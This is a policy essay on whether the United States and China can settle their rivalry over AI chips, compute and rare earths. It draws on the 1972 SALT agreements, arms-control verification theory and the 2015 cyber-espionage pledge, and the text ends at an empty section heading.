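# Can the United States and China settle their competition over AI, chips and other new technologies in security talks?

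## What the two countries compete over, and what negotiators could agree

The United States and China each treat the other's progress in a few technologies as a threat to national security. The main ones are advanced computer chips, the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them, and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Each government restricts what the other country can buy and spends heavily to stop depending on it. Since 2023 they have also negotiated about parts of this competition. The talks reached the presidents in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November. They should meet again in December.

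A settlement here means an agreement after which both sides stop treating a matter as a threat they must counter, whereas a truce or a rule only manages it. So far, the two governments seem to have managed parts of the competition and settled almost none of it. In CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), two Washington think-tank analysts saw little progress after the May summit on AI, cyber operations or export controls, the government rules that forbid or license sales abroad. That did not change when the presidents met in Shenzhen in November. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report.

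### The contested technologies

The disputes over chips, computing power, AI models and metals are connected because all four belong to one supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) traces it from raw materials and energy through chip production and cloud data centers to AI models, and then to the networks and devices where people use them. Whoever controls one link can restrict everything downstream. The United States and its partners control most of the middle of the chain, while China has strong control over the beginning.

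An AI chip is a dual-use good, meaning that it has civilian and military uses, and its maker cannot tell from an order which use the buyer intends. The processor that runs a shopping assistant can also sort satellite photographs for an air force. This is the basic American reason for keeping the best chips away from Chinese buyers. The machines that make chips matter at least as much. The smallest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the equipment commercially. A country that cannot buy it has to import its best chips or make chips with older methods.

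Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, works under that handicap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate its Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, an older chip from the American company Nvidia that is used as a standard for comparison. They rate Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5, a little more than three times the Ascend's performance. An earlier comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, put the gap between the two companies' best chips at about five to one and forecast seventeen to one by 2027. That forecast rests on product plans, which companies revise. There is also some dispute over whether the gap is widening. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese hardware as catching up, for example in the links that let many chips work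 as one machine, but adds that the leading Chinese developers have never relied mainly on domestic chips.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and analysts count it either in chips or in total operations. Its security value grows as models get better at working without supervision. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees." A country with more compute can put more of them to work at once, in offices or in the armed forces. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, at 18%, when measured by number of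 chips, because many of its chips are less powerful. Nearly all advanced AI chips, whoever buys them, pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture.

Estimates of the overall ratio range from seven to one (the Hoover Institution's *America and China*) to ten to one (RAND, 2025). Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China, and Cottier and Bye estimate that it has 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

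All this hardware is for frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Intelligence agencies can use these models to translate and sift more intercepted messages than any staff could read. Armed forces can use them to plan operations or steer drones, and weapons laboratories can use them to speed up design work. In cyber operations, a model can search software for flaws and write code to exploit them.

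The American lead in models is much shorter than the lead in compute, though its length depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, examines the best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained system, and measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the lag for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. In cybersecurity the lag is about twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places China's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in that field, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) published the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution article, puts the general lead of American laboratories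 at six to nine months.

Raschka's figure covers only models that the public can use. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be longer than three months. It could also disappear quickly. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) points out that a rival who steals a model's weights, or trains its own model on an American model's answers, could close much of the gap overnight. Nobody can copy a data center that way, so Parrack regards compute, where he puts the ratio at nine to one, as the real American advantage. He argues that the United States has room to slow its research, but one can accept his point about theft without wanting a slowdown.

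China can counter US chip controls by restricting rare earths. It does most of the world's rare-earth mining and an even larger share of the refining. Neodymium goes into the small, powerful magnets in electric motors and missile fins, and yttrium into heat-resistant coatings for jet engines. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit lists both among the minerals for which China promised to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages. It also records a promise to address concerns about Chinese restrictions on the sale of equipment and technology for processing rare earths. China therefore restricts both rare earths and the means of producing them, much as the United States does with chips. In November, Reuters, as carried by AsiaOne, still described rare-earth shipments as far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

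So each country can hurt the other, which gives both a reason to bargain, but also a reason to build the factories and refineries that would make bargaining unnecessary.

### The security dilemma

Some of this rivalry would exist even if neither government wanted to harm the other. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, and both end up arming.

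Software repair is one example. When a company finds a security hole, it publishes a fix, but the fix takes time to reach every user. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix, use it to find the hole, and break into machines that haven't been updated. This used to take an expert a long time. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, researchers at Epoch AI gave the job to GLM 5.3 in an offline test environment. Without human help, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have read files on the computer of anyone who opened the model's web pages in one of those versions, and sent them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome, though they think it might be possible with a stronger model or better instructions.

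Suppose an American agency trains a model purely to find and close security holes in the country's hospitals and power stations. Chinese hospitals run much of the same software, so to the Chinese government, the project looks like a tool for breaking into Chinese networks. Inspecting the model would not show otherwise, because finding a hole to close it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A prudent Chinese government would build its own model to protect its own hospitals, and a prudent American government would take that as proof that it was right to start.

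The American advantage in compute makes the problem worse. Parrack estimates that it is large enough for the United States to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China could field, and still outnumber China everywhere else. This may reassure American readers, but Chinese readers will notice the advantage left over after defense.

The example also suggests that diplomacy can help when the danger comes from misreading, as when one side mistakes a test or an accident for an attack. A phone call can help clear up the mistake, but it does not change the capability itself. Some American policy, such as export controls, has little to do with misreading. The controls exist to preserve a lead, and China would object to that lead even if it understood American intentions perfectly.

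### Four levels of result

Diplomats use the word "agreement" for outcomes that bind their governments to very different degrees. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

1. Regular talks. Officials meet on a schedule and exchange views. Neither side owes the other anything beyond turning up.
2. Confidence-building measures and rules of conduct. A confidence-building measure is a step such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding and leaves each side free to own what it likes. A rule of conduct is a promise about behavior, for instance not to steal trade secrets. A truce belongs here as a rule with an expiry date. So does a promised limit that nobody can check.
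3. Limits with verification. Each side accepts a ceiling or a ban on what it may build or do, and each has some means of checking that the other complies.
4. Settlement. Both sides stop treating the matter as a threat. The practical sign is that they dismantle their countermeasures; suspending them for a year does not count.

The results are ordered by how much they bind the two countries, not by how much good they do. A hotline that someone answers in a crisis may do more good than a ceiling that both sides evade.

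Moving to verified limits would be hard for AI, and the Horinger study helps show why. Cottier and Bye identified the buildings on commercial satellite images, counted the cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Outsiders can evidently find a large data center and judge its rough size. But a treaty ceiling would need a much more precise estimate, and satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing.

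### The summits and the officials behind them

The presidents' recent meetings began in Busan, South Korea, with a truce in the trade war. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reviews the meetings since then. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a Chinese state news dispatch, and ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) report the results from Washington.

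| Meeting | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busan | 30 October 2025 | Truce in the trade war, originally until 10 November 2026 |
| Beijing | Mid-May 2026 | New boards for trade and investment; Chinese promises on rare earths; no mention of AI or chips in the White House summary |
| Washington | 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents; truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
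| Shenzhen | 19 November 2026 | A plan to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", a phrase the two sides read differently |
| Miami (G20) | Due in mid-December 2026 | Possible further extension of the truce |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer handle the trade talks for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng handles them for China. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) covers their meeting before the Washington summit. The same officials now handle AI. The two sides held their first AI dialogue within the economic and trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Pentagon and China's Ministry of National Defense hold separate military talks.

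Economic officials are well placed to swap trade concessions, but they do not command the forces that would use AI in a war. The new Board of Trade does not cover the hardest issues either. The White House describes its subject as trade in "non-sensitive goods", which on any ordinary reading excludes advanced chips.

On the four levels, the AI dialogue counts as regular talks, the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, and the truce as a rule of conduct with an end date. None of the four meetings produced a verified limit on a contested technology. Some observers think that is too much to expect of summits. Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China told Reuters that keeping the holding pattern was "a significant step", given the American midterm elections and the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had just lost his job. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry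 official, expects little from Miami beyond stability, "and that's enough". He also said that Beijing now delivers on its promises one step at a time. Reuters noted that the concessions China holds back give it leverage if Washington takes a harder line.

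## Why the 1972 US–Soviet agreements limited one missile technology and not another

Unlike Washington and Beijing in 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on limits that each side could check, although each had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against the other. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements that May, together called SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned all but a token defense against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries went on to deploy more missiles with multiple warheads.

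### Interceptors and multiple warheads

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks an incoming warhead by radar and fires an interceptor to destroy it in flight. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) is one of several warheads that one missile carries and releases toward separate targets.

Missile defense usually costs the defender more than it costs the attacker to overcome it. The defender needs about one interceptor per warhead, while an attacker can put as many as ten warheads on a single missile, as the encyclopedia article *ABM treaty* points out. A government that saw its rival building a national defense could therefore respond fairly cheaply by adding warheads. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how some American officials concluded that defenses should be limited first, because under strict ABM limits neither side would feel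 pressure to build up its offensive forces to get through. The Soviet Union formally proposed an ABM-only deal in December 1970.

MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece. An attacker has to use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains no advantage. With three accurate warheads on each missile, it can aim at all 1,000 silos using 334 missiles and keep 666 in reserve.

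According to the State Department's summary of the ABM Treaty, each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. Neither country could build a nationwide defense or prepare a base for one. The treaty text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, also limits the radars at the missile field to two large ones and eighteen smaller ones. A 1974 protocol, in the United Nations treaty collection, cut the two areas to one. That left each side with at most 100 interceptors against more than 1,000 land-based missiles.

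The launcher ceilings were much looser. According to a Department of Defense history, the United States kept 1,054 ICBMs and 44 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union kept 1,618 ICBMs and 62 submarines. The United States could accept the lower numbers because it had more warheads, better accuracy and MIRVs.

### The bargaining over MIRVs

American negotiators proposed limits on MIRVs. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that May, explains why the two sides failed to agree. Both wanted to limit deployment, but the United States also wanted to limit testing, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit production and would not accept inspectors. Each proposal favored the side that made it. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so a test ban would have left only the Americans with a working design. A production ban would have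 stopped the Americans from using that design, and without inspectors they could not have checked whether Soviet factories were complying.

A blunter reason in the same notes is that MIRVs were the only offensive program the United States had under way. It had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s, so it gave up very little by agreeing to freeze launchers.

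Some American officials thought both sides could have verified a MIRV ban. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive describes inspection of warheads on deployed missiles as almost certainly impossible to negotiate and looks instead to a ban on flight tests. A MIRV is so complicated that it needs repeated flight tests before it can be relied on, and the other side's radars can track those tests from a distance. The ban would have covered every kind of multiple or maneuvering warhead. Each side would also have announced its other missile tests in advance and held them on agreed ranges. The Defense Department disputed one premise, that Soviet testing had not yet gone too far for such a ban to work.

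An advisory committee similarly suggested adding a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal on production and deployment. The committee noted in its advice, also in the National Security Archive, that the United States had never offered a test ban without also demanding on-site inspection.

A participant in the talks later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the American delegation had asked to add a production ban to its offer. Washington refused, even though the offer was plainly unacceptable to Moscow without one. Senior Soviet officials told the participant that their government would probably have agreed to a test ban, despite the American head start. This testimony is secondhand and concerns a choice the Soviet leaders never had to make, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed they were not ready for a ban. Still, verification problems do not easily explain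 Washington's refusal. Nixon and Kissinger also rejected a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment. Kieninger calls the episode "the MIRV mistake" in *Diverting the Arms Race*.

Verification made a ban difficult, but the American lead seems to have mattered at least as much. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds mixed motives behind the ABM Treaty too, with the Nixon administration using it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once. On that view, a government agrees to limit a technology when the limit also helps it compete.

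The American lead in MIRVs did not last, because the Soviet Union deployed its own from the mid-1970s and could fit more warheads on many of its missiles, which were larger. Warhead numbers rose on both sides while the launcher ceilings stayed in place. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could triple its warheads by putting three on each, without building new silos. Seven years after the agreements, the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* judged that they had failed to curb the Soviet buildup as Nixon's officials had hoped.

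A Western technology embargo ran alongside the talks. From about 1950 the United States and its allies kept joint lists of goods, including advanced computers, whose sale to the Soviet bloc they restricted. They coordinated the lists through a committee in Paris known as CoCom, which lasted until 1994. The SALT I agreements contain no terms on the embargo, though diplomats may have raised it in private. The two governments could evidently limit some weapons while the United States kept denying the Soviet Union technology. This would be harder to repeat with AI, because American chip controls cover the hardware that a limit on AI would probably have to count, whereas in 1972 the embargo and the arms limits mostly covered different goods.

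### What satellites could see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for what the two sides could and could not verify. For an arms limit to work, each side must learn enough about the other to catch cheating, but not so much that it could use the information to attack or outbuild its rival. More inspection makes cheating easier to catch but also reveals more that a rival could exploit. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, no deal is possible.

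Limits are easiest to agree on when each side can check them from outside the other's territory. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles with extensive inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union refused. By the time of SALT, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, which are large, fixed and slow to build, so Washington dropped its demand for inspectors. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites could count launchers.

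Satellites could not photograph the inside of a missile's nose cone, so a missile with three warheads could look the same as a missile with one. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to get close enough to learn something about the warheads, and American officials had worried since the 1960s that such inspections would reveal the design of American warheads.

The trade-off appears in different settings. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, whose construction spies and newspapers could follow, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspectors partly because it did not want France to learn that British stocks of war material were dangerously low. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even once it had given up its banned weapons. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also protected Saddam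 Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile that looked much like a permitted one made at the same factory. The United States devised a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

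### How quickly cheating has to come to light

A simple game shows why the speed of detection matters. In every round, two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If one cheats by racing while the other holds back, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each threatens to race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. Both value the future somewhat less than the present, so a point next round is worth d points now, with d between 0 and 1.

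Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Suppose that cheating stays hidden for k rounds. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterward, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d) in total. Holding back is at least as good if

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

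Two governments with a d of 0.9 can tolerate a delay of at most six rounds. Satellites helped SALT by keeping this delay, k, short.

In practice, k also includes the time the victim takes to react. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations, because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped complying. If American intelligence finds a violation after one round and officials argue about it for two more, k is three. The threat to race forever is also somewhat hard to believe, since racing would hurt the victim as much as the cheater.

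The threat of punishment can fail completely if a short lead is decisive, because the victim may no longer be able to punish the cheater. Let q be the chance that, by the time the victim finds out, the cheater is so far ahead that it will collect 5 forever. The condition becomes d^k × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5. If q is 0.25 and the victim finds out after one round, d has to be at least 0.67. If q is 0.5 or more, no value of d below 1 is high enough, however soon after the first round the victim finds out.

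Coe and Vaynman argue that, in theory, a deal could limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring were perfect and gave away no other secrets. Each side would know at once if the other started to build. Its response might be slow, but no slower than if the two had never made a deal. But perfect monitoring of an important weapon is what a government is least likely to allow.

### The commitment problem

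*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the decisive case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the game does not help, because a player may die the first time he loses.

This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but at least one will have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to keep its word. The security dilemma often depends on doubts about what the other side wants, but in Fearon's account a commitment problem prevents a deal even when the countries understand each other perfectly.

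His second example is a country whose power is growing. It might sincerely promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, it will have every reason to do so. Its rival may prefer to fight now. Suppose the two fight over something worth 1 per round, and the rising country's chance of winning a war will go from p₁ today to p₂ in the next round. In Fearon's model, the declining country gains by attacking first if

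d × p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)²,

where c is what the war would cost it. Take d = 0.9 and a chance of winning that starts at 50%. If it will rise to 55%, the left side is negative and the two can always find a peaceful bargain. If it will rise to 60%, attacking pays unless the war would cost the declining country more than 4, or 40% of the total value of what they are fighting over. The declining country need not expect an invasion later. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power drive this case, the gunslingers' case and a third one.

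In the third case, the countries bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. AI chips resemble those islands in that China may be stronger in the next round of talks if Washington sells them as a concession. But Fearon adds that this leads to war only when even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the military odds. Governments can allow chip sales in small amounts, so chips should be easier to bargain over than a strategic island.

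Countries have milder ways than war to hold off a rising rival. Coe and Vaynman's model treats an attack, sanctions and counter-arming alike, as ways of accepting a loss to keep a rival from gaining power. American chip controls fit that description, because the United States gives up sales now to avoid facing a stronger China later. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a forum essay, uses Fearon's argument to predict a significant risk that one country will attack another that is close to building AI far beyond human ability. That prediction depends on how suddenly AI would shift military power. If the shift is gradual, Powell's analysis gives much less reason to expect a war.

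The end of the ABM Treaty shows that an agreement can fail without secret cheating. Better satellites would not have saved it, because either side could leave openly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* explains that each could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States had far more money and technology than Russia. After the attacks of 11 September, the Bush administration continued with plans for a national missile defense, which the treaty prohibited, as the National Security Archive reported that autumn. The United States withdrew in June 2002, after the treaty had lasted thirty years.

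### Telling military from civilian use

Most of the technology that the United States and China compete over has civilian counterparts, while long-range missiles in silos have few. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) proposes two tests for technology with both military and civilian uses.

The first test is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on what it looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. The second test is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The more uses it has, the more an inspector is likely to learn about things the agreement does not cover.

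| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no new limits |

Nuclear technology is a useful comparison for AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only inspectors can tell which it is doing. Governments accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but it did not raise concerns about its other military secrets.

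In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning weapons that attack satellites, but several rounds failed. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. They also refused to let inspectors see satellites that their armed forces depended on.

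Vaynman and Volpe explain SALT differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By about 1970, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still stood on large open pads. On their account, this change mattered more than better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell from this case alone which mattered more. The difference between pads and silos does not explain why the agreements left MIRVs unlimited, since missiles with one warhead and missiles with several are both military.

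The evidence for the two tests is broad but not very deep. Vaynman and Volpe sort the history of 24 technologies into 29 episodes. By their own judgment, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Only five episodes fall in the group with the worst prospects, which they call the "dead zone." One of these is motor vehicles, which few governments would want to limit anyway. Another is biological technology, which is covered by a treaty that has no means of verification.

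### Chips and AI models

Advanced chips do badly on both tests. An owner can switch a chip from civilian to military work by loading different software. Data centers hold the secrets of many companies and perhaps some government agencies, so an inspector could learn much more than the number of chips. Vaynman and Volpe leave microprocessors out of their data because they are components, not weapons. They say such technologies would mostly fall in the dead zone, but also that rivals have had little reason to limit them. The lack of past treaties on chips is therefore weak evidence that such a treaty is impossible.

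Like missile silos, large data centers are hard to hide and take a long time to build, and few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. A ceiling on the total number of chips would not require anyone to tell military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motorized vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but would have severely damaged their economies. A low ceiling on all advanced chips would have the same drawback, while a higher one would do less economic harm but also restrain the two countries less.

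AI models are even harder to limit. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy in hours and store almost anywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because signs of military use would lie deep in the software, which governments would refuse to open for fear of exposing other systems. Outsiders can find a data center, as they could find a missile silo at the time of SALT, but the model inside is hidden from them, as the warheads were.

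The speed of AI development makes this worse. If the American lead of about three months in public models matters, an annual inspection would find a violation long after the violator had benefited. The same problem appears in the game, where monthly rounds would put k at up to twelve. Chips leave more time for detection, because a country has to build something big before it can evade a ceiling on a large scale. False alarms also make deals harder to sustain, because even an honest government may face punishment. Coe and Vaynman note this, but assume almost no false alarms. A civilian training run that looks like a military one could easily cause one.

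None of this makes limits on AI impossible. Rockets moved from one group to another within a decade when the two countries began to deploy them differently, and the INF sensor solved a problem that had looked political. Governments could keep military AI in separate facilities, or find ways of checking AI training that reveal less. In a newer book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible. But the MIRV talks suggest that even a workable method of checking may not be enough while one side is ahead and expects to stay ahead.

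For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to limit behavior instead of capabilities. Each side could then own what it likes and promise not to use it in certain ways. Neither side would have to open a data center or hand over a model. But the victim of a violation could respond only after the damage was done.

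## Two disputes that ended in a deal: commercial hacking and TikTok

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 that neither the United States nor China would hack companies to give its own firms an advantage. The promise covered only the governments' behavior, and both kept all their hackers. By American accounts, China was breaking the promise within about three years. Ten years after the hacking agreement, the two countries ended a long dispute over TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, by changing who owned and ran it in the United States. The TikTok deal closed in January 2026 and has held so far, although the two governments never had to agree on whether the app was dangerous.

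### The 2015 promise

The White House published the wording on 25 September 2015, at the end of Xi's state visit. Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft by computer of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors."

The last part of that sentence left both countries free to keep hacking for military and political secrets. Earlier that year, Washington had disclosed the theft of records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps files on federal staff. American officials suspected China. The promise would not have prohibited another theft of this kind, because such records give no company an advantage.

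The word "knowingly" left room for private hackers. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this because he could not vouch for every American either.

Obama said at the news conference that his government did not spy for commercial gain, so by its own account the United States gave up nothing. Xi, according to the interpreter, ruled out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning commercial advantage. Taken literally, that would also protect a defense contractor's missile designs. The two leaders described the limit differently within minutes of setting it, though Xi was probably just being brief.

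American pressure had been building for more than two years. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to one unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015, Obama authorized sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, and by late August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against China. On 16 September, the week before Xi arrived in Washington, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

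Obama announced no sanctions at the summit but kept the power to impose them. He said the question was whether actions would follow the words.

The two governments also set up a dialogue on cybercrime that would meet twice a year, led by a Chinese official of ministerial rank and by the US Attorney General and Secretary of Homeland Security. Its main purpose was to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with investigations. It came with a hotline that officials could use when a request ran into trouble. Neither the dialogue nor the hotline gave anyone the right to inspect anything.

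China seems to have taken the meetings seriously at first. It sent senior officials to the second round in June 2016 even after the US Homeland Security secretary pulled out because of the mass shooting in Orlando, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a similar one, which seems to have met only once.

### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), published nine months after the promise. FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed the activity of 72 hacking groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that between early 2013 and mid-2016 these groups were responsible for 262 break-ins to victims' networks, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

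Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their agreement. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that to avoid bad publicity. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's study.

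FireEye's chart counts active intrusions, so a break-in that lasts six months appears in six monthly totals. This makes the fall harder to interpret, because the total can drop even if hackers break into as many networks as before. For example, if hackers break into five new networks every month and stay in each for a year, 60 intrusions are active at any time. If the victims learn to remove the hackers after a month, the total falls to five.

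The national security blog emptywheel (2016) also pointed out that FireEye did not show where the decline had happened, and that companies often discover a break-in months or years later, which makes the most recent months seem to have had fewer break-ins than they did. FireEye's findings also depended on who its customers were.

Late discovery can hardly explain a fall that started two years before the data end, though. Fewer groups also seem to have been active. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The decline was probably real, but the figure Reuters took from the study, a 90% fall in two years, should be treated with caution (Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.*, 2016).

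### Why the hacking declined

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military and political reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. It treated the agreement as one event among many.

The reforms could have reduced commercial theft without any decision to please Washington. Xi was bringing the state's hackers under central control, and his anticorruption campaign made it riskier to use government resources for private jobs. However, the largest military reform, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015, too late to start a decline that began in 2014. The charges against the five officers in May 2014 fit the timing better, but so does a high-level committee on internet security that Xi set up that February.

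Some of the hackers may only have become better at hiding. After a report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, the group replaced much of its software and added techniques to avoid detection. Others may have changed targets. One group apparently stopped attacking organizations in the United States and broke into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan instead, though it still used hacked American servers. Another kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change across the groups, which is evidence against the idea that they all simply obeyed an order from Xi.

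Even an accurate count of break-ins could not have shown whether China was keeping its promise, because the promise concerned the purpose of a theft. In one case that ended in March 2016, hackers in an American technology company's network packaged data on navigation software, apparently to remove it. Navigation technology can guide a missile or a delivery van, and FireEye noted that outsiders cannot tell which use a thief intends without seeing where the data end up.

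American prosecutors had also blurred the same line. In August 2014, they charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology for three American military aircraft, the C-17, F-22 and F-35. FireEye lists the case as economic espionage, but many governments would regard a rival's fighter jet plans as an ordinary target for spies.

When the study came out, a senior Obama official told Reuters that the U.S. government was not yet ready to declare China in full compliance.

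### Accusations since 2018

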